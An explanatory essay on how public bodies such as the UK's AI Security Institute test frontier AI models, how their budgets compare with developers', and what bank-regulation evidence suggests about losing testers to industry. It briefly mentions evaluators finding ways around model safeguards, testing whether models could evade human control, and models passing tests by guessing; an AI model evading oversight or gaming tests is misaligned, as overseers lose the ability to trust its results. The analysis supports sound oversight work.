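# When regulated firms outbid regulators for testing talent, data and tools

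## Who tests frontier AI for the public, and with what

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies, called developers, build these models, mostly in the United States and China. One model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and, when its user connects it to the right tools, work through a task for hours without supervision. Governments worry about the same abilities that customers pay for, because a model that can find security flaws for a company can also find them for a criminal. Since 2023, several governments have therefore set up public evaluators for AI. A public evaluator is a government body that tests products or firms for safety, whether or not it can also issue binding rules.

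Public bodies were evaluating private firms' products and practices long before AI. Bank supervisors examine risk models, drug agencies review trial results, and the US road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies. The firm being tested can often outspend the public body testing it, on experts and much else. In frontier AI, the spending gap is very large. Whether that gap makes the testing worse depends first on what the tests involve and what resources they use.

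### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. The evaluator first chooses a risk. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, studies how much models can help with cyber attacks, how well their safeguards prevent misuse, and whether they could copy themselves or evade human control. The evaluator must then narrow the risk to something testable. "Danger to computer networks" is too broad to measure, so the evaluator might test whether a model breaks into a particular simulated network, unaided, within a set budget.

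Experts then write the tasks. For a cyber test, a security specialist builds the simulated network, plants weaknesses in it, checks that a skilled person can get through, and decides how to score partial success. For tests on biological or nuclear weapons, the experts often work elsewhere in government. IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated the costs of the US evaluator's work in detail, expects the evaluator to write those tests with partners such as the Department of Energy.

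Test tasks also become too easy as models improve. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to the UK Parliament by the minister for AI, cites the AI Security Institute's measurements of how long a cyber task the leading models can reliably finish. Length in such measurements normally means the time a skilled person would need. From late 2024 that length doubled every five months, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. Suppose the hardest task in a collection takes a skilled person eight hours, and the best model can reliably finish one-hour tasks. After three doublings, or fifteen months, the best model can finish every task in the collection, and the scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. IFP's costing assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, which looks optimistic, at least for cyber tests.

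The third requirement is access. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but most of the leading American models run only on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders can test them before release only if the developer grants access. Evaluators need the model as customers will get it to test its safeguards, but would rather have a version without safeguards to measure its capabilities, because a refusal looks much like an inability in the results.

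Running the test takes software and computing power. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a program, usually called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, and repeats this until the model finishes or the budget runs out. The evaluator repeats each task because results vary, and tries different scaffolds because a poor one can hide an ability. The AI Security Institute gives away its own testing software, Inspect, but computing power is harder to give away. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing in which the institute cautioned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

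Then people read the transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did. IFP points out that a single evaluation can produce hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. The score alone may mislead, because a model may have passed by trying answers until one worked, or failed because the question had a mistake in it. The evaluator can write up a finding for the developer, ministers or the public only after this reading.

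An evaluation uses skilled staff, expert-written tasks, access, computing power and software. IFP estimates that a fully equipped US evaluator would cost up to $84 million a year, including $24.6 million for the staff who develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for those who run the tests and track the field. It sets computing power at 8% of the cost of personnel and overheads, or a little under $6 million. On those assumptions, most of the cost of testing is paying people. The UK institute's warning about cheap tests suggests that the computing share may be too low.

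### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside a government department. According to a ministerial answer of April 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its role is to build an evidence base on AI risks and inform government decisions. It tests leading models before and after release, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research.

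AISI has no legal power to approve, restrict or penalise, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that AISI is not a regulator and lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British system.

So far the important developers have often chosen to let AISI test their models. In a House of Lords exchange of June 2026, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister confirmed that AISI had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their launch. A peer complained in the same exchange that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released Fable regardless. Anthropic was free to make that decision, and testing in Britain has remained voluntary since.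 *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records that on 30 November 2026 the prime minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, though it cannot spend that money itself. A national supercomputer can run open-weight models and AISI's own experiments, but not closed models whose files stay with the developer.

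AISI's place in government is less settled than its budget. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in July 2026 ministers were setting up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the change to take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI would keep its momentum.

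### CAISSI in the United States

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when the commerce secretary turned its mandate towards national security and foreign models. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

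CAISSI manages agreements under which developers let it assess their models and hear its feedback. It also tests foreign models and, in theory, coordinates other federal agencies' work on AI risk. No statute sets out these duties. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to the centre. Testing is voluntary here too, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its results.

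Recent policy relies even more on the companies' own efforts. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has since launched a task force to carry out its Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers. The plan allows for an industry body that would set safety and security standards for its own members.

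CAISI's headcount is less certain than AISI's. Transformer wrote that AISI had more than three times as many staff, which suggests CAISI had a few dozen. That is consistent with IFP's cost model, which puts the yearly cost of one technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000. At that rate, $15 million, the higher of the two published figures for the centre's funding, would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

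The US centre is small, but Transformer reports that many people rate its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found. This is thin evidence, because a body that cannot publish may still report privately, but little else is public about what the centre's tests find.

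### The EU AI Office

In the European Union, by contrast, the public evaluator is also a regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of the most capable models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate their own models and to assess and reduce the risks they find. The Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can run its own evaluation, appoint outside experts to help, and require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

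In Europe, developers must test their models. The Office may test them too, but the Act does not require it to examine every new model before release.

In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff. That figure is hard to compare with AISI's 100, because the Office also promotes research and the use of AI in industry, and only one of its several units works on model safety. Its money comes from the Commission's administrative budget and wider digital programmes, so it has no annual testing budget to compare with the British and American ones. The Office buys some of its capacity from outside, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on AI safety.

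### What the budget figures count

Press reports differ on the size of the funding gap between Britain's AISI and CAISSI in the United States. An Associated Press report of 8 November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. In July, Transformer put it at about $15 million, with the British budget almost six times as large. The British figures come from AISI's description of itself, the government's multi-year Spending Review of June 2025 (covered in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*), and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

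| Body | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | The money Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026 (ABC News, IFP) |
| CAISSI | About $15 million | The same $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 (Transformer, IFP) |
| AISI | £66 million | Funding per financial year, as stated before the autumn 2026 Budget (AI Security Institute) |
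| AISI | £240 million | Several years' money from the 2025 Spending Review (Civil Service World) |
| AISI | £120 million | An addition announced in October 2026 (HM Treasury) |

The two published ratios are compatible. At about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million, which is nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million. The ratios differ only because the $15 million includes the loan. Counting the loan made sense in July, but it covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the second of those ended on 30 September, so by November $10 million was probably the better figure. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for the following year.

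The British figures are also consistent with each other. The Spending Review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, so £240 million is between £60 million and £80 million a year, a range that includes the £66 million figure. The extra £120 million will widen the gap with Washington. If the Treasury spread it over three years, AISI would have a little over £100 million a year, around fourteen times CAISI's $10 million. The £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office attributes to the Budget does not show what AISI can spend, because it covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing.

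### What the developers spend

Even the better-funded of these two evaluators has far less money than the companies it tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and for training models, not counting staff pay. That is more than fifty times AISI's annual £66 million, and the industry has grown a great deal since. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $49 billion of research and development costs for the same year, though that covers all its products and not only AI. According to the Treasury's October announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the whole of AISI's latest funding increase.

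None of these figures is a budget for safety testing. Developers seldom publish that number, and it would depend on what the company counted as safety testing, since an engineer who measures a model's hacking ability for a safety report may also be measuring it for the sales team. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how much more they spend on testing than the public evaluators do. The research totals show how much a developer could pay if it wanted the same security specialist or block of computing time as AISI.

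## What it means to outbid a regulator

OpenAI's $5 billion of spending on computing in 2024 took nothing directly from AISI, which could still run the same tests. But when a developer hires a security specialist AISI was about to hire, AISI loses a recruit. Budget comparisons don't distinguish between these two situations, and they leave out cases where a firm does not share resources it already has.

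A firm outspends a public evaluator when it spends more on testing without depriving the evaluator of anything. It outbids the evaluator when it wins a resource by paying more, so the evaluator cannot have it. It withholds when it has something the evaluator needs, such as test records or the model itself, and will not sell it.

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld new models from AISI in September 2026. On the 22nd, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The case is unusual because a government reportedly requested the withholding. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second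 Act*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) attributes the news of the reversal to the Telegraph. AISI could presumably have paid for the released models like any other customer, but no budget would have bought back its early access.

The three situations call for different remedies. More money helps an evaluator that firms are outbidding. It does little for one that lacks access, because access requires legal power or the firm's goodwill. An evaluator that firms merely outspend may not need a remedy.

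### Rival and non-rival resources

A firm can outbid an evaluator only for a rival resource, meaning one that others can't use while someone is using it. An expert's working hours are rival, because a specialist who spends Tuesday attacking a simulated network for OpenAI cannot spend the same Tuesday doing it for AISI. Computing time is rival too, at least in the short run, because a chip running one job is not free for another.

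Published methods and open-source tools are non-rival, meaning one organisation's use of them doesn't limit another's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use AISI's Inspect software, and it works no worse for AISI as a result. A developer with a thousand times AISI's money cannot take Inspect away, but it could hire the engineers who maintain the software, which might have much the same effect after a few years.

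In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out that many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once, but that a firm may hoard its data for fear that a competitor will use it to displace the firm. A firm facing a safety test has another reason to hoard, since the data may reveal a fault. So when a public evaluator lacks data, it is usually because a firm has withheld it. The exception is when an outside supplier sells exclusive rights to the highest bidder, since a firm can then outbid the evaluator.

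Secret test questions fit neither category well. Two evaluators can use the same question without interfering with each other, but once the tested firm has seen it, the firm can train its model on the answer. A correct answer is then no evidence of ability. Evaluators therefore hold out some tests, meaning they hide the questions from the firms they test. This is hard with closed models, because the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to study them.

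### The argument in five premises

Economists made a similar argument about banking after the 2008 crash. Philippon and Reshef (2009), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry*, traced pay and education in American finance over a century and found both unusually high before the 1930s and again after the 1980s. An article from the University of Virginia (2009) quotes their conclusion that "it was impossible for regulators to attract and retain highly skilled financial workers". In their view, regulators lacked the skill to understand the industry and so could not regulate it effectively.

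The full argument, with data and tools added to people, runs as follows:

1. Firms can pay more than public bodies for the people, data and tools that testing needs.
2. Price decides where these resources go.
3. With less of them, a public body's findings are less accurate.
4. The errors favour the firm.
5. Nothing else the public body has makes up for the loss.

Someone who rejects only the fourth premise can still conclude that public testing gets worse, but not that the firm gains from it. Dropping any other premise leaves no reason, in this argument, to think that the firm's money does harm.

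The British government is far richer than any AI developer, so it is odd to say that firms can pay more than a state. If each of AISI's hundred or so technical staff cost $1 million a year (an illustrative figure), the total would be around $100 million, less than AISI may soon receive each year. In practice, public pay is much lower. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Director AISI* offers £100,000 to £162,500. The first premise is safest as a claim about what public bodies currently pay, which a government could change.

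Pay may also matter less than the argument assumes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite offering lower salaries than the private sector. Speed may be part of the explanation. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI's candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission, which polices fair hiring in the British civil service, let AISI fill some specialist posts without the usual open competition, provided that it kept to agreed limits and interviewed candidates several times. AISI's chief technology adviser says the process let it compete successfully for people in demand worldwide. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri link to the Commission's article as their evidence, so the two sources aren't independent, and the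 Commission was describing its own success. Neither piece gives the number of candidates who turned AISI down or staff who left.

An evaluator with fewer resources does not always reach less accurate findings. Some questions need only a small sample, and once the evaluator has that, more staff and computing add almost nothing. The two calculations below show how the third premise could be true of one kind of test and false of another.

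Testing mistakes could tilt the final record towards the firm even if no one acts in bad faith. An inexperienced tester can raise a false alarm as easily as miss a real fault, but the firm will contest a false alarm, with good lawyers and better data. It may not know about a missed fault, and has little reason to complain if it does. So even if the two kinds of error were equally common at first, more of the missed faults would go uncorrected. Where the firm carries the burden of proof, though, missing evidence counts against it.

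The fifth premise leaves out everything a public body has besides money. Some public bodies have legal powers over the firms they test, as the EU AI Office does. A public evaluator may also see unreleased models from several competing developers, which none of those developers can do, and may be able to consult classified intelligence. AISI lacks the legal powers but has the other two advantages, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Whether such advantages are large enough to offset a loss of staff or computing probably depends on the industry.

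### Checking a claim

Checking means testing a stated claim, often by sampling. Suppose, as an illustration, that a firm reports the results of several thousand safety tests and that 10% of them are false. The evaluator picks 30 at random and runs them again. Each has a 90% chance of being a true result, so the chance that all 30 are true is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%. The evaluator therefore catches at least one false result with probability

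1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

American food inspectors rely on the same formula. The Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives it as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of the population that breaks the rules and n is the number of samples.

Re-running 30 results gives the evaluator about the same chance of catching a false one whether the firm reported 3,000 or 300,000, and however much it spent producing them. The evaluator has to choose the sample itself, and a re-run has to show reliably whether the original result was false, which is harder with AI models because their answers vary. The evaluator also needs a larger sample when fewer results are false. If only 1% were false, 30 re-runs would catch one about a quarter of the time, and the evaluator would need about 300 to reach 95%.

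A more serious limit of checking is that re-running the tests a firm reported will not reveal that it left out its worst one. The firm has made no false claim about the omitted test.

### Searching for a flaw

Searching means looking for a flaw that nobody has pointed out. If a hidden flaw shows up in an average of one run per 1,000, an evaluator that has the budget for 1,000 runs has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). With 10 runs, the chance is about 1%.

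Searching uses the same formula as checking, with different numbers. But an evaluator that is checking knows where to look and can usually decide in advance how many false results would matter, while one that is searching doesn't know where the flaw is or how rare it is. The table shows what a hundred times as many runs would add in each case.

| What the evaluator is looking for | Chance with fewer runs | Chance with 100 times as many |
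|---|---|---|
| A false result, when 10% are false | 96% (30 runs) | Almost 100% (3,000 runs) |
| A flaw that shows in 1 run in 1,000 | 1% (10 runs) | 63% (1,000 runs) |
| A flaw that shows in 1 run in 100,000 | 0.01% (10 runs) | 1% (1,000 runs) |

A spending gap thus matters far more for searching than for checking. In the last row, even the richer side will probably find nothing, although millions of customers may run into the flaw after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day.

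A way to find rare behaviour with less computation would shrink the gap. If a behaviour has probability p, ordinary sampling takes 1/p attempts on average to produce one example. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other methods could produce examples with less computation that also resembled the ones a model gives unprompted. The researchers drew a billion responses from a small language model, identified those that showed unwanted behaviours such as profanity, and chose 21 tasks in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about one in ten to one in 100,000. None of the methods met both requirements. Writing special instructions for the model took little computation but produced unrepresentative examples, and further training on genuine examples caught up with ordinary sampling only after about a million runs. The methods that need little computation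 may still be useful to an evaluator that wants a single example, typical or not.

Jones and colleagues instead tried to predict rare failures without waiting for them to occur. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the bad behaviour, even when it had not done so, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method reduces the number of test queries needed, and because it is public, no firm can outbid AISI for it. But its forecasts depend on the test queries resembling those the model will receive in use, and they can vary with the queries sampled. Most of the experiments also relied on the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which a developer can decline to share.

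Searching for flaws also brings diminishing returns, which limit what a rich firm gains from its money. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the technique of feeding a program generated inputs until it fails. They used data from almost 300 open-source programs to calculate what more machines would have achieved. Twice as many machines would find the known bugs in half the time, but each new bug might require doubling the machines again. If every doubling brings one new flaw, a firm with a hundred times the evaluator's computing power finds only six or seven more flaws. That may still be a large difference for safety, since one serious flaw can be enough to cause harm.

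A skilled tester is more likely than random testing to find a flaw in any given run. Suppose a flaw appears once in every 1,000 random runs, but an expert who knows where models of a certain kind tend to fail can write tests that reveal it once in every 50. Ten of the expert's runs then have an 18% chance of finding the flaw, which is the same chance as about 200 random runs. If a firm hires that expert away, the evaluator's chance of finding the flaw falls as much as if it had lost 95% of its computing budget.

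### Four hard cases

A firm that hires an agency's best tester by offering a higher salary has outbid the agency, whatever its motive. Under American competition law, the purpose of the hire matters. In the Ninth Circuit's *Universal Analytics, Inc. v. MacNeal-Schwendler Corporation* (1990), a software company had hired five of its main competitor's six key technical employees, and training a replacement took two years. One executive had written "we wound UAI again" in a memo recommending another hire. The appeals court still found the hiring lawful. It held that predatory hiring means acquiring talent to deny it to a competitor rather than to use it, and the company had put all five to work at once. That test is too narrow for judging harm to public testing, because the agency loses the tester whether or not the firm gives them work. The case also suggests that people may leave for reasons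 other than pay. The five had approached the company themselves, their raises were at most 20%, and all but one had been unhappy in their old jobs. An agency that loses people for such reasons may not keep them by paying more.

A firm that signs scarce experts to exclusive contracts is outbidding the agency even if the experts do little work for it, because it buys hours the agency could have used. If only a dozen people in the world can write a certain biological test and eight have signed, the agency may be unable to hire any of the eight at any price until their contracts end. A clause that forbids the experts to discuss what they already know is withholding instead, because a larger agency budget would not remove it.

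A firm that runs a hundred times more tests than the agency is normally just outspending it. The agency can do everything it did before, and if the firm fixes the flaws it finds, the public is safer. Böhme and Falk's figures suggest that a searcher with less money using the same method would then find few remaining flaws. When computing is scarce, however, the firm's demand may raise the price until the agency can afford fewer runs, which is an indirect form of outbidding. If the firm finds a flaw and tells nobody, it is withholding rather than just outspending.

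A firm that shares its results freely does none of the three. The results are non-rival, and they save the agency much of the work of searching, because it can re-run a reported failure instead of having to find it. But the firm chooses which results to share. If it leaves out the damaging ones, it is withholding them, and the agency will learn of them only through its own search.

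## Pay, skill and the loss of examiners

If one expert's test runs are worth twenty random ones, it matters a good deal who employs the expert. The second premise of the argument is that pay decides this. Economists have worked out a more careful version, in which pay decides where some people work but not others. It plainly doesn't decide for everyone, since some testers stay with the public evaluator when they could earn more at a firm.

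*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models workers who choose between banking and financial regulation. Each worker has either high or low skill, defined only as how often they succeed. A banker succeeds by making a profitable investment, and a regulator by establishing whether a banker has misbehaved. High-skill workers are better at both jobs by the same proportion, so neither type is relatively better suited to regulation. Competition between banks pushes a banker's pay up to what the banker earns for the bank.

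Regulators also get an intrinsic benefit from the job besides pay, such as a sense of public service, the enjoyment of power, or training that will be useful later. In the basic model everyone values this benefit equally, so it does not rise with skill as pay does. Most of the model's results follow from this difference.

### Why the ablest leave first

The model also includes the money bankers can make by breaking the rules, which this example leaves out for simplicity. Suppose a success pays 100 in a bank and 80 at the regulator, a failure pays nothing in either job, and the intrinsic benefit of regulating is worth 12.

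A worker who succeeds half the time can expect to earn 50 at the bank and 40 at the regulator. Staying at the regulator costs this worker 10 in pay but brings a benefit worth 12, so the worker stays. A worker who succeeds 90% of the time can expect to earn 90 at the bank and 72 at the regulator. Staying would cost this worker 18 in pay, more than the benefit of 12, so the worker leaves.

In general, a worker with success rate q gives up 20q by staying, and will stay as long as 20q is no more than 12. The dividing line is a success rate of 60%. When banking booms, the line moves down:

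| What a success pays in a bank | Who leaves a regulator that pays 80 |
|---|---|
| 92 | Nobody |
| 100 | Anyone who succeeds more than 60% of the time |
| 110 | Anyone who succeeds more than 40% of the time |

As bank pay rises past 92, the regulator loses its workers in order of skill, starting with the one who never fails. At 110 it loses even the one who succeeds half the time. Cutting pay at the regulator would have the same effect as raising it at the bank.

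The regulator can stop this while paying less than the bank. If it pays 87 for a success while the bank pays 100, the 90% worker gives up only 11.7 and stays, as does the less able one. Paying 88 would keep everybody. But the regulator's pay has to rise with the bank's, and once the bank pays 110, the regulator has to pay about 97 to keep the 90% worker.

The example overstates public employers' flexibility by letting the regulator pay by results. A typical public salary depends on grade. If the regulator paid everyone a flat 60, a worker who succeeds 90% of the time would give up 30 by staying, while one who succeeds half the time would earn more than any bank would pay. Bond and Glode show that flat pay can arise without civil service rules. When workers dislike risk and employers can't observe skill, less able workers prefer a safe salary and able ones accept bonuses to distinguish themselves,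 so an employer with mostly less able staff ends up paying mostly fixed salaries.

### Why the sorting can be efficient

Keeping the best people may still be a poor use of a regulator's money. In Bond and Glode's example, able workers succeed two-thirds of the time and the others one-third. A success is worth 300 to a bank, so it pays able workers 200 on average and the others 100. Either type would accept 50 less to work for the regulator, which can therefore hire an able worker for 150 and a less able one for 50. The able worker costs three times as much but is only twice as productive.

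With 300 to spend, the regulator could hire two able workers, who would produce 1.33 useful reports between them, or six less able ones, who would produce 2. A regulator that wants as many useful reports as possible will hire less able workers until none are left, and will hire more of them if its budget grows. This is why Bond and Glode conclude that bigger budgets would not close the skill gap, and why the gap appears in their model even when the public sector is richer than the banks.

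They also prove that, with the regulator's budget fixed, the outcome is efficient in the sense that no other allocation of workers would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The proof assumes that banks receive the whole value of their successful investments, so that moving talent into banking is as good for society as it is for the banks. It does not address whether the budget is the right size.

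The assumption that matters most for safety testing is that enough less able workers can do the work of able ones. This is reasonable for checking reported results, since six ordinary testers can probably re-run more of them than two brilliant ones. It is much less reasonable for writing a test on biological weapons, or for searching, where six people who don't know where to look may find nothing. Bond and Glode acknowledge that if workers of different skill cannot replace each other at all, the work itself determines the mix of workers. So the case for tolerating a skill gap is weakest in searching, where the spending gap also matters most.

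Losing staff does harm even when it is efficient. In the model, a boom leaves the regulator with fewer staff, less skill on average and more bankers to watch, so misconduct rises. Weak enforcement then makes banking more attractive to anyone tempted to cheat, which raises what the regulator must pay to recruit. Bond and Glode find that this feedback could leave two countries with similar budgets at quite different levels of misconduct.

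All of this is theory, and their evidence for the intrinsic benefit among financial regulators is mostly quotations from regulators. They do cite a Financial Times report from August 2010 that resignations at Britain's Financial Services Authority had doubled in a quarter. Private firms were hiring again, which fits the model, but the government had also just announced that it would split up the regulator, so staff may have left because its future was uncertain, regardless of pay.

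### When American regulators could pay more

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of American mortgage lenders failed, Congress decided that bank regulators needed better staff. In 1989 it exempted several federal banking agencies from the general pay scale that covers most federal office workers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and the firms that trade on it, stayed on the general scale until 2002. For over a decade, examiners at the banking agencies did similar work to those at the SEC but earned up to 40% more than some SEC staff.

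The figures below show the percentage of staff who left the SEC in each fiscal year. They come from *Pay Parity Implementation*, the plan for higher pay that the agency sent to Congress after gaining the power to set its own pay scale.

| Fiscal year | SEC examiners | Examiners at other agencies | SEC attorneys | Attorneys across government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 6.5 |
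| 1995 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| 1996 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 1997 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| 1998 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 15.2 | 7.1 |
| 1999 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| 2000 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| 2001 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

Over the eight years, the SEC lost an average of 11.2% of its examiners a year, and the other agencies lost 7.4%. The gap was widest in 1999 and 2000, at the peak of the stock market boom. Examiners at the other agencies, most of whom worked for the better-paid banking agencies, largely stayed in their jobs during the boom. Bond and Glode's model would predict this pattern if the banking agencies had paid enough to keep their staff and the SEC had not.

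The agencies differed in more than pay, though, which complicates the comparison. In 1994 and 1996 examiners at the other agencies left at a higher rate than the SEC's, even though they were paid more, perhaps because those agencies were shrinking after the crisis. The two groups also had different outside offers. Securities firms were probably more eager to hire in 1999 than banks were, and they would have wanted people who knew the SEC's rules.

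According to the SEC, departing employees overwhelmingly gave higher private-sector salaries as their main reason for resigning. Senior attorneys were leaving for jobs that paid between $185,000 and $250,000. In autumn 2001, more law students turned down the agency's job offers than accepted them. These accounts probably exaggerate the role of pay somewhat, because the agency was asking Congress for money to raise salaries, and people who resign find it easier to tell their employer that the new job pays more than to complain about a manager.

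According to the same document, examiners who left in 1992 had served an average of 2.9 years, and by 1999 that had fallen to 1.9. The SEC tried to examine each investment adviser and fund company once every five years, so a typical departing examiner would rarely have visited the same firm twice.

Pay parity arrived in 2002, but turnover across the whole SEC staff had already dropped from 13.8% to 8.5% in fiscal 2001. Anyone who compared 2000 with the years after parity would credit the new pay scale with that earlier drop. The SEC attributed part of the drop to a smaller pay rise for attorneys, accountants and experienced examiners, which the government's personnel office approved in March 2001, about halfway through the fiscal year. The technology boom had also ended by then, and private firms were hiring fewer people.

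Turnover by grade is consistent with the idea that modest pay rises keep some people and not others. In 2001, turnover fell from 14.8% to 8.7% in the second-highest grade on the general scale, but only from 11.5% to 11.0% in the highest. The most senior staff may have had outside offers that a modest rise couldn't match. But grade is a poor measure of skill, and a single year's figures for one grade could easily be noise.

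The agency's earlier pay rises are more informative in some ways, because they covered only certain professions. In 1992 it began paying attorneys and accountants with securities experience about 10% above the normal rate. Its recruitment and retention problems eased for a while, until general pay rises that these employees could not receive erased the difference. It raised economists' pay in 2000, and by the time of the plan it had gained eight more economists than it had lost. Eight is a small number, but the two episodes suggest that raising pay can keep some staff even if it stays well below private salaries, as long as the rise lasts.

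The SEC never asked to match law firms' pay, and said that it neither could nor should. It sought to keep employees who were leaving because even other regulators paid much more, rather than those leaving for very large private salaries. This approach is close to paying 87 when the bank pays 100.

What happened after 2002 is hard to attribute to pay, because the market for securities lawyers was weak, the collapse of the energy company Enron had made the SEC's work prominent, and Congress was enlarging the agency's budget. Better pay also did not prevent discontent among the staff. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that many current and former SEC employees complained of low morale and distrust of management.

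### Two agents for almost 500 lenders

The third premise is that a regulator will not reach the same findings after losing many of its staff. Turnover figures don't establish this, because they show only who left. The best evidence comes from an office move.

Until 1989 the US government supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, through twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks. Thrifts took deposits and lent mostly to people buying homes. The bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states from Mississippi to New Mexico. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas, chiefly because Dallas had much better air connections. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Nearly all of those who remained were clerical or junior staff.

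Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that only two supervisory agents made the move. They divided the district between them on a map and had nearly 500 thrifts to supervise. By the later years of the crisis, about three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum. Replacements arrived slowly, partly because the Reagan administration ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983. Many of the new examiners were trainees.

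The move is useful to economists because it reduced supervision for a reason unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Supervisors usually watch troubled lenders more closely, so a simple comparison can make supervision look harmful. Kandrac and Schlusche studied federally chartered thrifts, which faced the same rules in every state, and compared the change in the Dallas district with the change in all other districts. This difference-in-differences design uses the other districts to estimate what would have happened in the Dallas district without the move. The two groups had followed parallel paths before the move.

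The researchers measured the share of each thrift's assets in riskier property investments, such as commercial buildings and land development. In the Dallas district that share was about 7.5% at the start of the study. After the move it rose by about 5 percentage points more than in other districts, or about 3.5 points more after adjusting for differences in local economies and the thrifts themselves. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. Thrifts across the country had very little capital left by then, so even moderate losses on the extra loans could bankrupt them.

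Texas was also in an oil and property boom, which could instead explain the extra risk-taking. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this in several ways. Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri both produced little oil, but only Arkansas was in the Dallas district, and its thrifts took on more risk. Thrifts in the Dallas district also took on more risk than those in other oil states. Within the district, Texan thrifts behaved no differently from the rest.

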